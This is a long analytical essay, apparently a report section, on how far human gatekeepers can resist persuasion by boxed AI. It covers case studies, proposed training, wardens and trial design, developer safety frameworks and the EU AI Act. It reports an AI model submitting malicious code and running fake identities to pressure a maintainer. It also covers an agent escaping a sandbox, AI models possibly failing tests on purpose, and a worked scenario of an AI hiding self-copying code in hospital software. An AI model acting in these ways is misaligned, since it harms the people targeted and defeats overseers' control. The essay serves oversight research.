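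The project's rules made it easier to refuse. They required a human to take part in every contribution and show that they understood the change, so Shambaugh could turn the agent away without judging its code. The agent complained that he had rejected the code for reasons other than its quality, and a rule of this kind will exclude some good work. It also does not protect a maintainer from blackmail, and Shambaugh wondered what would have happened if the agent had found a real secret to use against him.

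A more serious case came to light in July 2026, during AISI tests of how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of the filters that prevent misuse. Its *Incident Report* says that models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

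The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It credited human review and ordinary good practice. For example, a member of the public suspected the code and examined it safely. But AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The obstacle was people's vigilance, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

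Reuters later identified the member of the public as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. After he warned the maintainer, two accounts argued against him, and he did not know that an AI controlled both. In the Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026), he says their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", so he checked again. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help evaluate it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the code on security grounds.

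Demir was right from the start, but two strangers who agreed with each other nearly talked him out of it. Running the code gave him evidence that did not depend on what anyone said. Claude was a less independent check, because Anthropic had also made the model behind the attack. Nobody had assigned Demir to review the code, so the project had a second reviewer that day only because he took an interest. Reuters could not reach the maintainer to ask what would have happened without him.

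The model's own account of its conduct was no help in judging the danger. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An AI may therefore correctly tell a gatekeeper that a plan is harmful and still carry it out.

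This model misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, under unusual conditions. That rate does not show how often people give in, because the incident includes only one serious attempt and one refusal. AISI cautions that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is. They also leave out any attempt that succeeded without anyone noticing.

### What the cases have in common

The cases involve very different people, but the table shows that most of them turned on whether someone or something could contradict the persuader.

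| Case | Time under pressure | What could have contradicted the persuader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton prison | Months | Bag searches and supervisors, both largely absent | Gave way |
| Kentucky restaurant | 3½ hours | A senior manager, whom nobody called until the end | Gave way |
| Lemoine | Months | Colleagues, who failed to convince him | Took the AI's side |
| blaked | Several days | Mainly his own technical knowledge | Became attached |
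| Petrov | Minutes | His knowledge of the system, and later the radar | Held |
| Shambaugh | Days | A written policy | Held |
| July 2026 incident | Up to four days | A volunteer who ran the code himself | Held |

The restaurant manager and Mitchell were both isolated despite having people around them. The manager was in a busy building, but the caller kept her on the line and claimed to have her boss on another. Mitchell worked among colleagues but couldn't tell them her secret. She could have reported the first improper gift without serious consequences, but by the time she was smuggling blades, confessing would have meant prison. Two gatekeepers whom a laboratory puts in the same room may still have no one to confide in, especially if they would lose their jobs for admitting a small mistake.

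Small favours mattered in the two worst cases, Clinton and Kentucky. Each request was only a little worse than one the person had already granted, and refusing it would have meant admitting that the earlier favours were wrong. The obvious remedy is to enforce the rules even on trivial things, so that a guard refuses to carry any parcel, including one with a blade hidden in it. This is tedious, and it was the first thing the staff at Clinton stopped doing.

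Urgency mattered in the hoax calls, where an apparent police investigation left no time to think. It played little part at Clinton or in Lemoine's change of mind, which each took months. A mandatory delay would probably have saved the restaurant employee, because the manager would have spoken to her own boss. It would not have stopped Mitchell, who had plenty of time to reconsider and kept going.

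None of these features reliably separates the people who gave way from those who held. Petrov held despite extreme time pressure and having to make up his own mind. Lemoine had colleagues to consult and all the time he wanted, but he gave way. Many prison employees work alone with prisoners for years, under pressure to do small favours, and never smuggle anything in. To find out how much each feature raises the risk, researchers would need records of those employees too, and prisons have no reason to write long reports about guards who turn down small gifts.

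## Procedures proposed for gatekeepers, and how far each has been tested

Gatekeepers in the AI-box games had no training, no colleagues and no written rules, and people who discussed the games online soon suggested adding all three. One commenter wanted gatekeepers to play the AI's part a few times first and to study the techniques armies teach soldiers for resisting torture. A second proposed that nobody sit alone with the AI, that a release require many people's consent, and that anyone who began to waver leave the job. A third asked how a laboratory could know that its training worked, since it would have to test people against a superhuman AI and could not risk a single failure.

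Babcock and colleagues argued in 2017 that an organisation could carefully screen and train its few gatekeepers, but they did not say what the training should contain. They also proposed outside supervision, which the laboratory would test with varied drills, and stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers from one run to the next. They expected such measures to be cheap enough for a responsible laboratory to adopt even while competing with others.

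Tom Davidson's *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) suggests a way to write the curriculum. Developers would:

1. train an AI, in a secure setting, to convince people of true and false statements by any means that work
2. have another AI study the conversations and describe the manipulative techniques in terms that people can understand
3. teach those techniques to human overseers and to simple AI detectors
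4. repeat all this for each new generation of AI before putting it to use.

The AI that people actually worked with would not have been trained in manipulation, so its overseers should know the tactics before it did.

In 2025 other writers proposed detailed staff rules under which only a few specialists, with no access to the laboratory's other systems, would talk to new models. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, outlined a course to teach AI companies' employees to recognise bribery, persuasion and deception, report anything suspicious, and discuss any request for more access with colleagues and superiors. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that it works. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also describes selecting and training overseers as a continuing research challenge. Nobody appears to have tested any of these schemes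 as a whole, but experiments and case records are relevant to most of their parts.

### Selection

Selection is meant to screen out people whom an AI could easily persuade. The AI-box games showed that confidence is a poor predictor of resistance. One of the 2025 proposals is to choose people with emotional stability, calm under stress and a small online profile, which would give the AI less information to identify them by. These criteria are reasonable guesses, but there is no direct evidence that any of them predicts resistance to an AI.

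A laboratory could test candidates by having an AI try to persuade each of them 20 times and rejecting anyone who gives way. Someone who gives way in 5% of conversations would have about a 36% chance of passing, so the test would remove most such people. But someone who gives way in 1% of conversations would pass 82% of the time. If the laboratory needs people who give way only once in 1,000 conversations, it would have to test each candidate hundreds of times to distinguish them from people who give way once in 100.

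People also change after they pass. The American nuclear weapons programme removed about 4% of its screened staff each year, which is a reason to repeat the tests every few months. The tests should also include good requests, or the laboratory will end up with gatekeepers who are good at refusing requests but not at judging them.

### Training against weaker AI persuaders

Training addresses pressure that a gatekeeper can learn to notice. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, came close to testing the old advice to play the AI's part first. They had 274 American adults either watch a video about the history of AI or spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The players predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, picked the replies that would earn the highest score, and wrote persuasive messages about losing weight.

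Each participant then met an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The game reduced the odds of giving in by 42%. If half of untrained people would agree to a request, about 37% of players would. The result only just reached statistical significance, the money was imaginary, and Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the game. Players also agreed less often to the charitable donation, so the game may have made them harder to persuade of anything.

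Another experiment gives less support to role-play. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that having people write a manipulative message added almost nothing to the effect of a simple briefing. They also point out that most evidence for inoculation comes from videos, games and posts. It may not carry over to a conversation in which helpful and manipulative messages alternate, which is what a gatekeeper would face.

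A more realistic course would give trainees requests from a live AI persuader, most of them good, and tell them afterwards which ones were harmful. People need this feedback to stop trusting an unreliable adviser. Davidson also suggests occasionally slipping a deceptive AI into overseers' normal work so that they don't become lazy. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. With such drills, gatekeepers would see harmful requests more often, and people are less likely to miss things they see often.

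Military resistance training seems less suitable. It prepares soldiers to withhold information from captors they know to be enemies, whereas a gatekeeper has to cooperate with the AI all day and refuse it only occasionally.

Training would also take time that a laboratory may not have. Davidson mentions that a cautious laboratory with a three-month lead over its competitors might use up the whole lead on experiments on people. The practice AI also has to be weaker than a superintelligence, or the training would be dangerous. Davidson guesses that his method might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they otherwise could, but he writes that it "won't scale to superintelligent AI". Some persuasion techniques may be impossible for people to understand, and an AI that knew the purpose of the exercise could withhold its best ones.

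### Does the training create dangerous knowledge?

Davidson compares his plan to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it, and he lists leaks among the risks. One reader objected that criminals, advertisers and autocrats could use any technique that worked, and that most people would still be defenceless when it leaked.

This is a weak objection to teaching known techniques, because fraudsters already know them and books for prison staff have described them for decades. According to Komissarov, researchers have shown weakened examples of manipulation to about 5.4 million YouTube users in 90-second videos. Inoculation also seems to protect people against some arguments that the training left out, so a course may not need the most powerful version of each technique.

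The objection is much stronger against using AI to search for new techniques. A technique that defeats trained, suspicious professionals would probably work even better on everyone else. A laboratory could limit the danger by keeping the examples on isolated machines, teaching gatekeepers the warning signs without the full script, and deleting the AI it trained to manipulate people. But gatekeepers who leave will take some of the knowledge with them. If the search turns up a technique that no training can counter, the laboratory should stop people from talking to AIs that might use it, and would then have no reason to keep the script.

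### Release criteria written beforehand

A gatekeeper who has to invent a standard during the conversation may adopt the AI's. The laboratory can prevent this by writing down in advance what it will approve, what evidence it requires, and who may change these criteria. Anyone who finds a fault in the criteria would report it to those people, who would never change the criteria to settle a pending request.

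The evidence comes from individual cases. A written policy helped the matplotlib maintainer refuse an AI agent, but a written rule did not stop the strip-search hoax. The criteria therefore need to cover claims of authority and emergency explicitly.

Strict criteria will still leave gaps. An AI can study the criteria and design a request that meets them, or help draft the next version. Strict criteria will also lead staff to refuse some good requests that nobody foresaw.

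### Short, slow and structured messages

Limits on the AI's messages are meant to stop it from overwhelming a tired reader. They have the best experimental support of any measure here, because current AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. One of the 2025 proposals would allow less than one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour. Another would limit each session to 30 minutes and each day to two hours. The AI could also be required to fill in a fixed form stating what it wants, why, and what alternatives would be acceptable, so that staff can compare requests and notice missing answers.

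Good human persuaders change people's minds, and a more capable AI might need fewer words to do so. The strictest limit on an AI's output that Babcock and colleagues describe allows only a few yes-or-no answers in a shuffled order. Ten such answers can convey at most 1,024 different messages, which leaves almost no room for persuasion or for complex output such as a drug design.

### No private or repeated contact

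A gatekeeper who talks to the same AI for months may become attached to it, and the AI may learn how to influence that person. To prevent this, a laboratory could put two people in every conversation, change the pair often, and erase what the AI remembers about them. A weaker AI could also rephrase the gatekeepers' messages to hide their personal style.

The cases of Lemoine and the Clinton prison show why long, private relationships are a concern. So far, experiments give less reason to worry about the AI knowing its target. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave an AI persuader the personality scores of some participants and their answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing, but this did not reliably make it more successful. However, a questionnaire reveals much less about someone than months of working together.

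Erasing the AI's memory may make it forget useful things about the project, and the AI could keep information despite the erasure by leaving notes to itself in the files it produces. Two gatekeepers in the same conversation can both fall for the same argument, so adding a second gatekeeper helps mainly against bribery, attachment and secrets.

### A second team that reads only the record

The second team never talks to the AI. It reads the request and the supporting files, and votes before the two teams discuss them. Like the maintenance worker in the hoax call, its members have no earlier concessions to justify.

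Reading also seems safer than talking, since conversation persuaded people more than a written message did in the large British study. But if the record contains the AI's arguments, both teams may fail for the same reason. It would be better to give the second team the facts and code without the arguments and let it run its own tests, as the student who uncovered the July 2026 attack did.

The second team may double the staff costs, and it can't read everything. If one message in 1,000 is manipulative and the team checks 100 at random, it has only about a 10% chance of seeing any manipulative messages. Random checks can find common misbehaviour, but the team would have to examine every request for an irreversible action.

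### A compulsory delay

A delay protects people who are exhausted, frightened or temporarily carried away, as SoundLogic and the restaurant manager were. But an AI's effect on opinions can outlast the delay, so waiting is useful mainly because it gives staff time to check facts and consult other people.

An AI that can wait loses nothing from a delay, and it may time its requests so that waiting looks cruel. Waiting will sometimes be harmful, so the laboratory could require the delay only for actions it can't undo.

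### Rotation and debriefing

Rotating staff is meant to break up attachments and careless habits. One of the 2025 proposals would change the staff every two or three months, and another includes an exit interview about how favourably staff have come to see the AI. There is no direct evidence that either measure works. Interviews may miss a great deal, since most people in one experiment did not flag any of a chatbot's planned manipulations.

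Rotation also exposes more people to the AI. Suppose one screened gatekeeper in 50 would release it given the chance. A permanent staff of four has about an 8% chance of including such a person. If the laboratory replaces all four every two months, 24 people will do the job in a year, and the chance rises to about 38%. Rotation is therefore safest where several people must agree to a release.

Debriefing works only if gatekeepers can admit small mistakes without losing their jobs.

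### An AI assistant that flags manipulation

An AI assistant can detect pressure that a tired person overlooks. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this with 120 people who each made four decisions in conversation with an AI: whom to hire, how to invest, which business strategy to propose, and which files a coding agent could use. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the participant's whole home directory. Half of the conditions included a *warden*, a second, weaker AI that read the conversation and privately advised the participant when it detected manipulation.

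The persuader achieved its goal in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. In the decision about files, which is the closest to a gatekeeper's job, the warden reduced the persuader's success by 39 percentage points. Unlike the alerts in the DISARM experiment, the warden's alerts depended on it detecting the manipulation itself. But even without training in how to evade the warden, the persuader succeeded almost a third of the time.

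The warden also reduced the success of honest AIs by 8.6 points. In the hiring decision it often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates for an attempt to steer the participant. False alarms may also lead staff to ignore the warden or switch it off, as Babcock and colleagues warned about automatic alarms in general. Warnings may work better when they don't interrupt a person's main task. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded such warnings much less often than ones that interrupted them.

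Using a warden means the laboratory has to trust a second AI. One answer is to use a weak model, which would be less capable of an elaborate plot. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations in which AI models played every part. The persuader succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than its target, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the persuader. The weaker warden therefore provided most of the benefit. However, the gap in ability between these models was far smaller than the gap between a warden and a superintelligence would be.

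The laboratory can also let the assistant stop requests but never approve them. A disloyal or mistaken assistant could then waste time but couldn't release anything by itself, though it could still do harm by staying silent about a request it should stop. Davidson would use several narrow detectors and have people check a random sample of their verdicts. This would catch a detector that often makes mistakes, but probably not one that fails only on the most important request.

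### One request from beginning to end

A boxed AI that has spent six weeks designing a drug for a fatal heart disease in children might ask for network access to search a public protein database. It might write that without access, the work will take four months longer and 200 children will die in that time.

The laboratory's rules forbid a live connection but allow staff to bring in data on new disks. The gatekeeper therefore offers to have someone download the database, which would give the AI the information without the connection. Participants in the warden experiment made similar compromises when they offered a coding agent particular files instead of a whole folder.

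But if the AI's figures are right and the two-day delay holds up the drug, about three children will die because of it. The gatekeeper can check the death rate against public statistics, but can't easily check whether the database will save four months.

A far abler AI would make a less obvious request. It might accept the disk, finish the design, and then ask the laboratory to run a program on hospital computers to calculate each patient's dose. The program would work, but a hidden function in it would also copy the AI to the hospital's network. The table compares the two requests.

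| Measure | Plea for network access | Request to run the dosing program |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | The gatekeeper recognises urgency and an appeal to pity | The gatekeeper sees no manipulation to resist |
| Written criteria | Forbid any live connection | Allow software that passes specified tests |
| Short, structured messages | Reduce the plea to a claim that staff can check | Fit the request, but not the thousands of lines of code |
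| No repeated contact | Leaves the AI no friendship to appeal to | Makes no difference |
| Second team | Votes no | Reads and tests the code, and finds nothing wrong |
| Delay | Allows time to find the alternative | Allows time for more tests of the same kind |
| Rotation and debriefing | The gatekeeper admits to feeling guilty, and a colleague takes over | Nobody has anything to report |
| AI assistant | Flags the mention of dying children | Gives no warning |
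| Result | Staff bring in a copy of the database | The hospital runs the program, and the AI escapes |

In the second case, the staff approve the program because they can't distinguish it from a harmless one. Nobody gives way to pressure or breaks a rule, and more training in resisting persuasion would not help the staff tell the difference. They could have their own programmers write the software from scratch, or accept only code simple enough to verify. Either rule would block this route, but the laboratory would lose some of the expertise it built the AI to provide, and would need a similar rule for everything else the AI designs.

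### A trial that would test the scheme

A decisive trial would measure whether gatekeepers release the AI, not how far their opinions move. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a useful template in which a participant does an ordinary job with an AI's help, such as debugging code, while the AI secretly tries to get the participant to take one specific action, such as revealing a password or running a privileged command. The action has to look risky enough that people won't take it casually, but not so terrible that nobody would consider it.

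To adapt this for gatekeepers, researchers could recruit people with the technical background a laboratory would want and randomly assign them to receive training or not. Each would work with the AI for a week and decide whether to approve its requests, most of which would be good. Gatekeepers would lose a substantial bonus if they wrongly released the AI. To give them a real reason to approve requests as well, the researchers could donate to a children's hospital for every good request they approved. A commenter on the AI-box games suggested a release button that actually shuts the AI down, which would let researchers count releases safely as long as the gatekeepers believed the button would release the AI.

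The persuasive AI should be prepared for the gatekeepers' training. Its developers could give it the course material and let it practise on trained people who take no further part in the study, then stop changing it before the trial starts. They should prepare a second version in the same way, using untrained people, so that each group faces an AI adapted to it. The researchers would count both wrongful releases and wrongful refusals.

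Some forms of pressure would remain untested. Dassanayake and colleagues think blackmail, bribery and coercion may be unethical to try on people, and suggest testing them on AI models instead. But models are poor substitutes for people. Fan and colleagues note that an AI persuaded other AIs to hand over money in up to 57% of OpenAI's tests, while a similar set-up persuaded only 32.4% of the untrained people in their own study. Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted people's decisions well.

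The trial would also have to be large. If training halved the release rate from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 435 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it halved the rate from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 per group.

Even a perfect result would leave considerable doubt. If *n* independent trials produce no release, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which

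(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If no gatekeeper releases the AI in *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the release rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 trials without a release give an upper bound of about 1%. A gatekeeper with a 1% failure rate would be almost certain to release the AI at some point in 1,000 conversations. Dassanayake and colleagues give a stricter example of an acceptable result: 99% confidence that the AI succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. That would take about 4,600 trials of every task without a release, or almost 90 years of gatekeepers' time per task if each trial lasted a week.

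The trials also have to be independent. From three hundred conversations with the same ten gatekeepers, researchers would learn a lot about those ten but much less about the next person the laboratory hires. Testing the complete scheme would take even more people, because each trial would need its own second team.

The bound would apply only to the persuader tested, under the conditions of the trial. A more capable model would need a new trial, which the laboratory would have to run before it knew whether its gatekeepers could safely talk to that model.

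## What researchers, developers and lawmakers expect of human oversight

Nobody can test human overseers against a superintelligence before one exists, so laboratories and governments must rely partly on expert judgement when deciding how far to trust those overseers. The experts disagree, and many have a stake in the answer. Developers earn money from the systems that people would oversee, and some of the best-known sceptics campaign against building a superintelligence.

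### Researchers who expect every human check to fail

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. They do not ask for better gatekeepers, because they think an AI with unsafe goals would search for any weakness people had overlooked, including ones that have nothing to do with the gatekeeper.

Yampolskiy, who once proposed a protocol for tighter confinement, has since argued that no method would give people full control of a superintelligence. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it waits for a safe place. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order,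 and might stop at a gym because it judges that the passenger needs exercise. A car that obeys literally will carry out dangerous orders, but each step away from literal obedience reduces the passenger's control. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both complete control and complete safety.

This is a good argument against expecting an override button to be perfect, but it doesn't show that partial control is worthless, and it gives no estimate of how often a gatekeeper would fail.

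### Hinton and Christiano in Toronto

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, both spoke about human control at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton compared supervising a far more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult". He added that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. In 2025 he had named one, a baby controlling its mother, which works because the mother cares about the baby. He therefore suggested building AI that cares about people, an approach that relies on the AI's motives rather than on human gatekeepers.

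Christiano told an audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He explains that after a takeover, anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Such an estimate can't be checked against past takeovers, but it carries some weight because Christiano has worked on human oversight for years and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

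Two of Christiano's reasons apply directly to gatekeepers. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he thinks an AI that wanted to undermine human control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. It might then leave a well-trained gatekeeper alone and try to persuade a manager, a customer or a minister instead. Christiano also said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour. In a trial of gatekeepers, an AI that recognised the test could deliberately fail to persuade anyone, and the laboratory would conclude that the gatekeepers' training had worked.

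### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad range of defences, including alignment. They call societal resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a careful gatekeeper at one laboratory would not protect against the same capabilities elsewhere. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, however quickly its capabilities improve.

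Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, precautions that work against skilled human manipulators may also work against AI. AI has since been more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in Hackenburg's experiments. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because changing an opinion on housing or giving a few pence to charity is hardly acting against one's interests.

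A resilient society can recover from many failures of oversight, such as a fraud or a damaging cyberattack. Resilience is much less reassuring if one wrongful release of an AI might be impossible to reverse. People who disagree about that possibility will also disagree about how much a gatekeeper matters.

### Surveys of researchers

No survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether trained gatekeepers could contain a superintelligence. Katja Grace and colleagues came closest in late 2023, when they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and a minority who gave much higher figures raised the mean to 19.4%. These answers are three years old, and the question combines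 losing control with a catastrophe, so someone who expected a loss of control without lasting harm would have given a low number.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) reports a more recent survey of a wider group, 386 technology experts. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and key social functions within ten years. The experts favoured reforms led by institutions over leaving individuals to cope alone. But the survey concerned society's ability to adapt, so it provides little evidence about whether one person could refuse an AI's request.

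### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over humanity's future.

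Under the limits described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

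They also concede that good intentions in the AI would not be enough. Even if the AI is perfectly aligned, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A gatekeeper who approves a design that no human expert can follow faces a similar problem. Limiting the gap in ability is a sensible response, since in calculations by Engels and colleagues, oversight generally became less successful as the gap widened.

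The weak point is the measure OpenAI suggests, *perplexity*, which scores how well a model predicts text. Later training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger, as with the two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues compared. A model could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still become much better at persuading its overseers.

OpenAI says it has already paused once, in September 2026, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training *sandbox*, an isolated environment much like a box. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks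 is long enough to give a few gatekeepers a course, but not to prove that the course works. The strict standard described earlier would require 4,600 week-long trials for each task, and a laboratory would need about 770 gatekeepers working at once to finish them in that time.

### Persuasion in the developers' safety frameworks

The large developers publish *safety frameworks*, documents that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Since the start of 2025, the frameworks have diverged in how they treat persuasion.

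| Developer | Position before 2025 | Change since then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities | Removed it from the framework in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Had no threshold for manipulation | Added an exploratory threshold in September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Considered persuasion too poorly understood for a commitment | Rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 |

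OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a "critical" level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if safeguards could not bring it below that level. The 2025 version leaves persuasion to other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These may limit propaganda, but they do not protect an employee whom the model is trying to persuade. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, August 2026), from the campaign group ControlAI, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had also dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached dangerous levels.

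Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It classes manipulation as *misuse*, a danger that comes from people using the model to manipulate others. Google therefore requires safeguards against manipulation only when it releases a model to outsiders, and not when the model is used by its own staff, who would include any gatekeeper.

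A different threshold covers models that might undermine human control themselves. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use, and may limit what the model can do, monitor its reasoning or give it further alignment training. Persuading overseers would arguably count as evading oversight, but Google's definition does not mention persuasion.

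Google's security measures are closer to the procedures proposed for gatekeepers. For models that reach the manipulation threshold, Google recommends a level of security that may include background checks and a team that looks for insider threats. For models that substantially speed up AI research, it adds measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone. These measures guard mainly against theft and tampering, and Google does not list training in resisting persuasion among them.

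Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation and loss of control separately, and outside testers took part in the manipulation assessment. But the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adopted in February 2026 replaced that promise with a more flexible system centred on a safety roadmap, recommendations for the whole industry, and published risk reports with provision for outside review. Outside reviewers could do some of the work of a second team that never talks to the AI, provided they receive the underlying evidence.

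### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law turns human oversight into a set of duties. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps to diagnose patients. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
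- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have checked it separately. EU or national law can waive this second requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

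Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 would rarely apply to a boxed superintelligence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more relevant. Developers who sign it agree to assess the risks of losing control of a model and of harmful manipulation, including manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. OpenAI did so months after dropping persuasion from its own framework.

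China has also made human control an official aim. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), lists preventing loss of control as a principle and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

### Green's criticism and the replies

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that people can't do what rules like Article 14 ask of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid governments to leave a decision entirely to a machine, some give officials the power to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes, and Green cites experiments in which people did this badly.

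His second objection is that such rules can do harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, then blame the official when something goes wrong. A laboratory could use a gatekeeper in the same way, to justify running an AI it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both. A laboratory following this approach would test its gatekeepers before the AI starts work and cancel the project if they fail.

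Other scholars accept much of the evidence but think better design can make oversight work. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes that institutions assume overseers will sometimes fail, and use safeguards such as limited terms, collective decisions and review by others. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. A law can grant the power, and training can strengthen self-control. But overseers won't understand the situation well enough if the AI is beyond human comprehension, and a persuasive AI can change their intentions.

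Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that besides catching errors, a person may be there to explain a decision, take responsibility for it, or treat the person affected with dignity. These are good reasons to keep a human in a court or a benefits office even if the human rarely improves the decision, but they don't justify keeping a gatekeeper in front of a superintelligence, because only the decision matters there.

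### Main defence or one layer

None of these researchers, companies or lawmakers proposes a trained gatekeeper as the main defence against a superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues and Google would combine human oversight with many other safeguards. The oversight required by Article 14 is one of several duties, which also include risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and security. Still, the overseer may be the only person able to notice that the software has wrongly rejected an applicant.

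OpenAI's proposal comes closest to making human oversight the main defence, because its first limit depends on whether people can still monitor the models. If developers overestimated how well people could do this, they would set the limit too high. The AI would also benefit from that mistake, and could encourage it by appearing easier to understand than it was.
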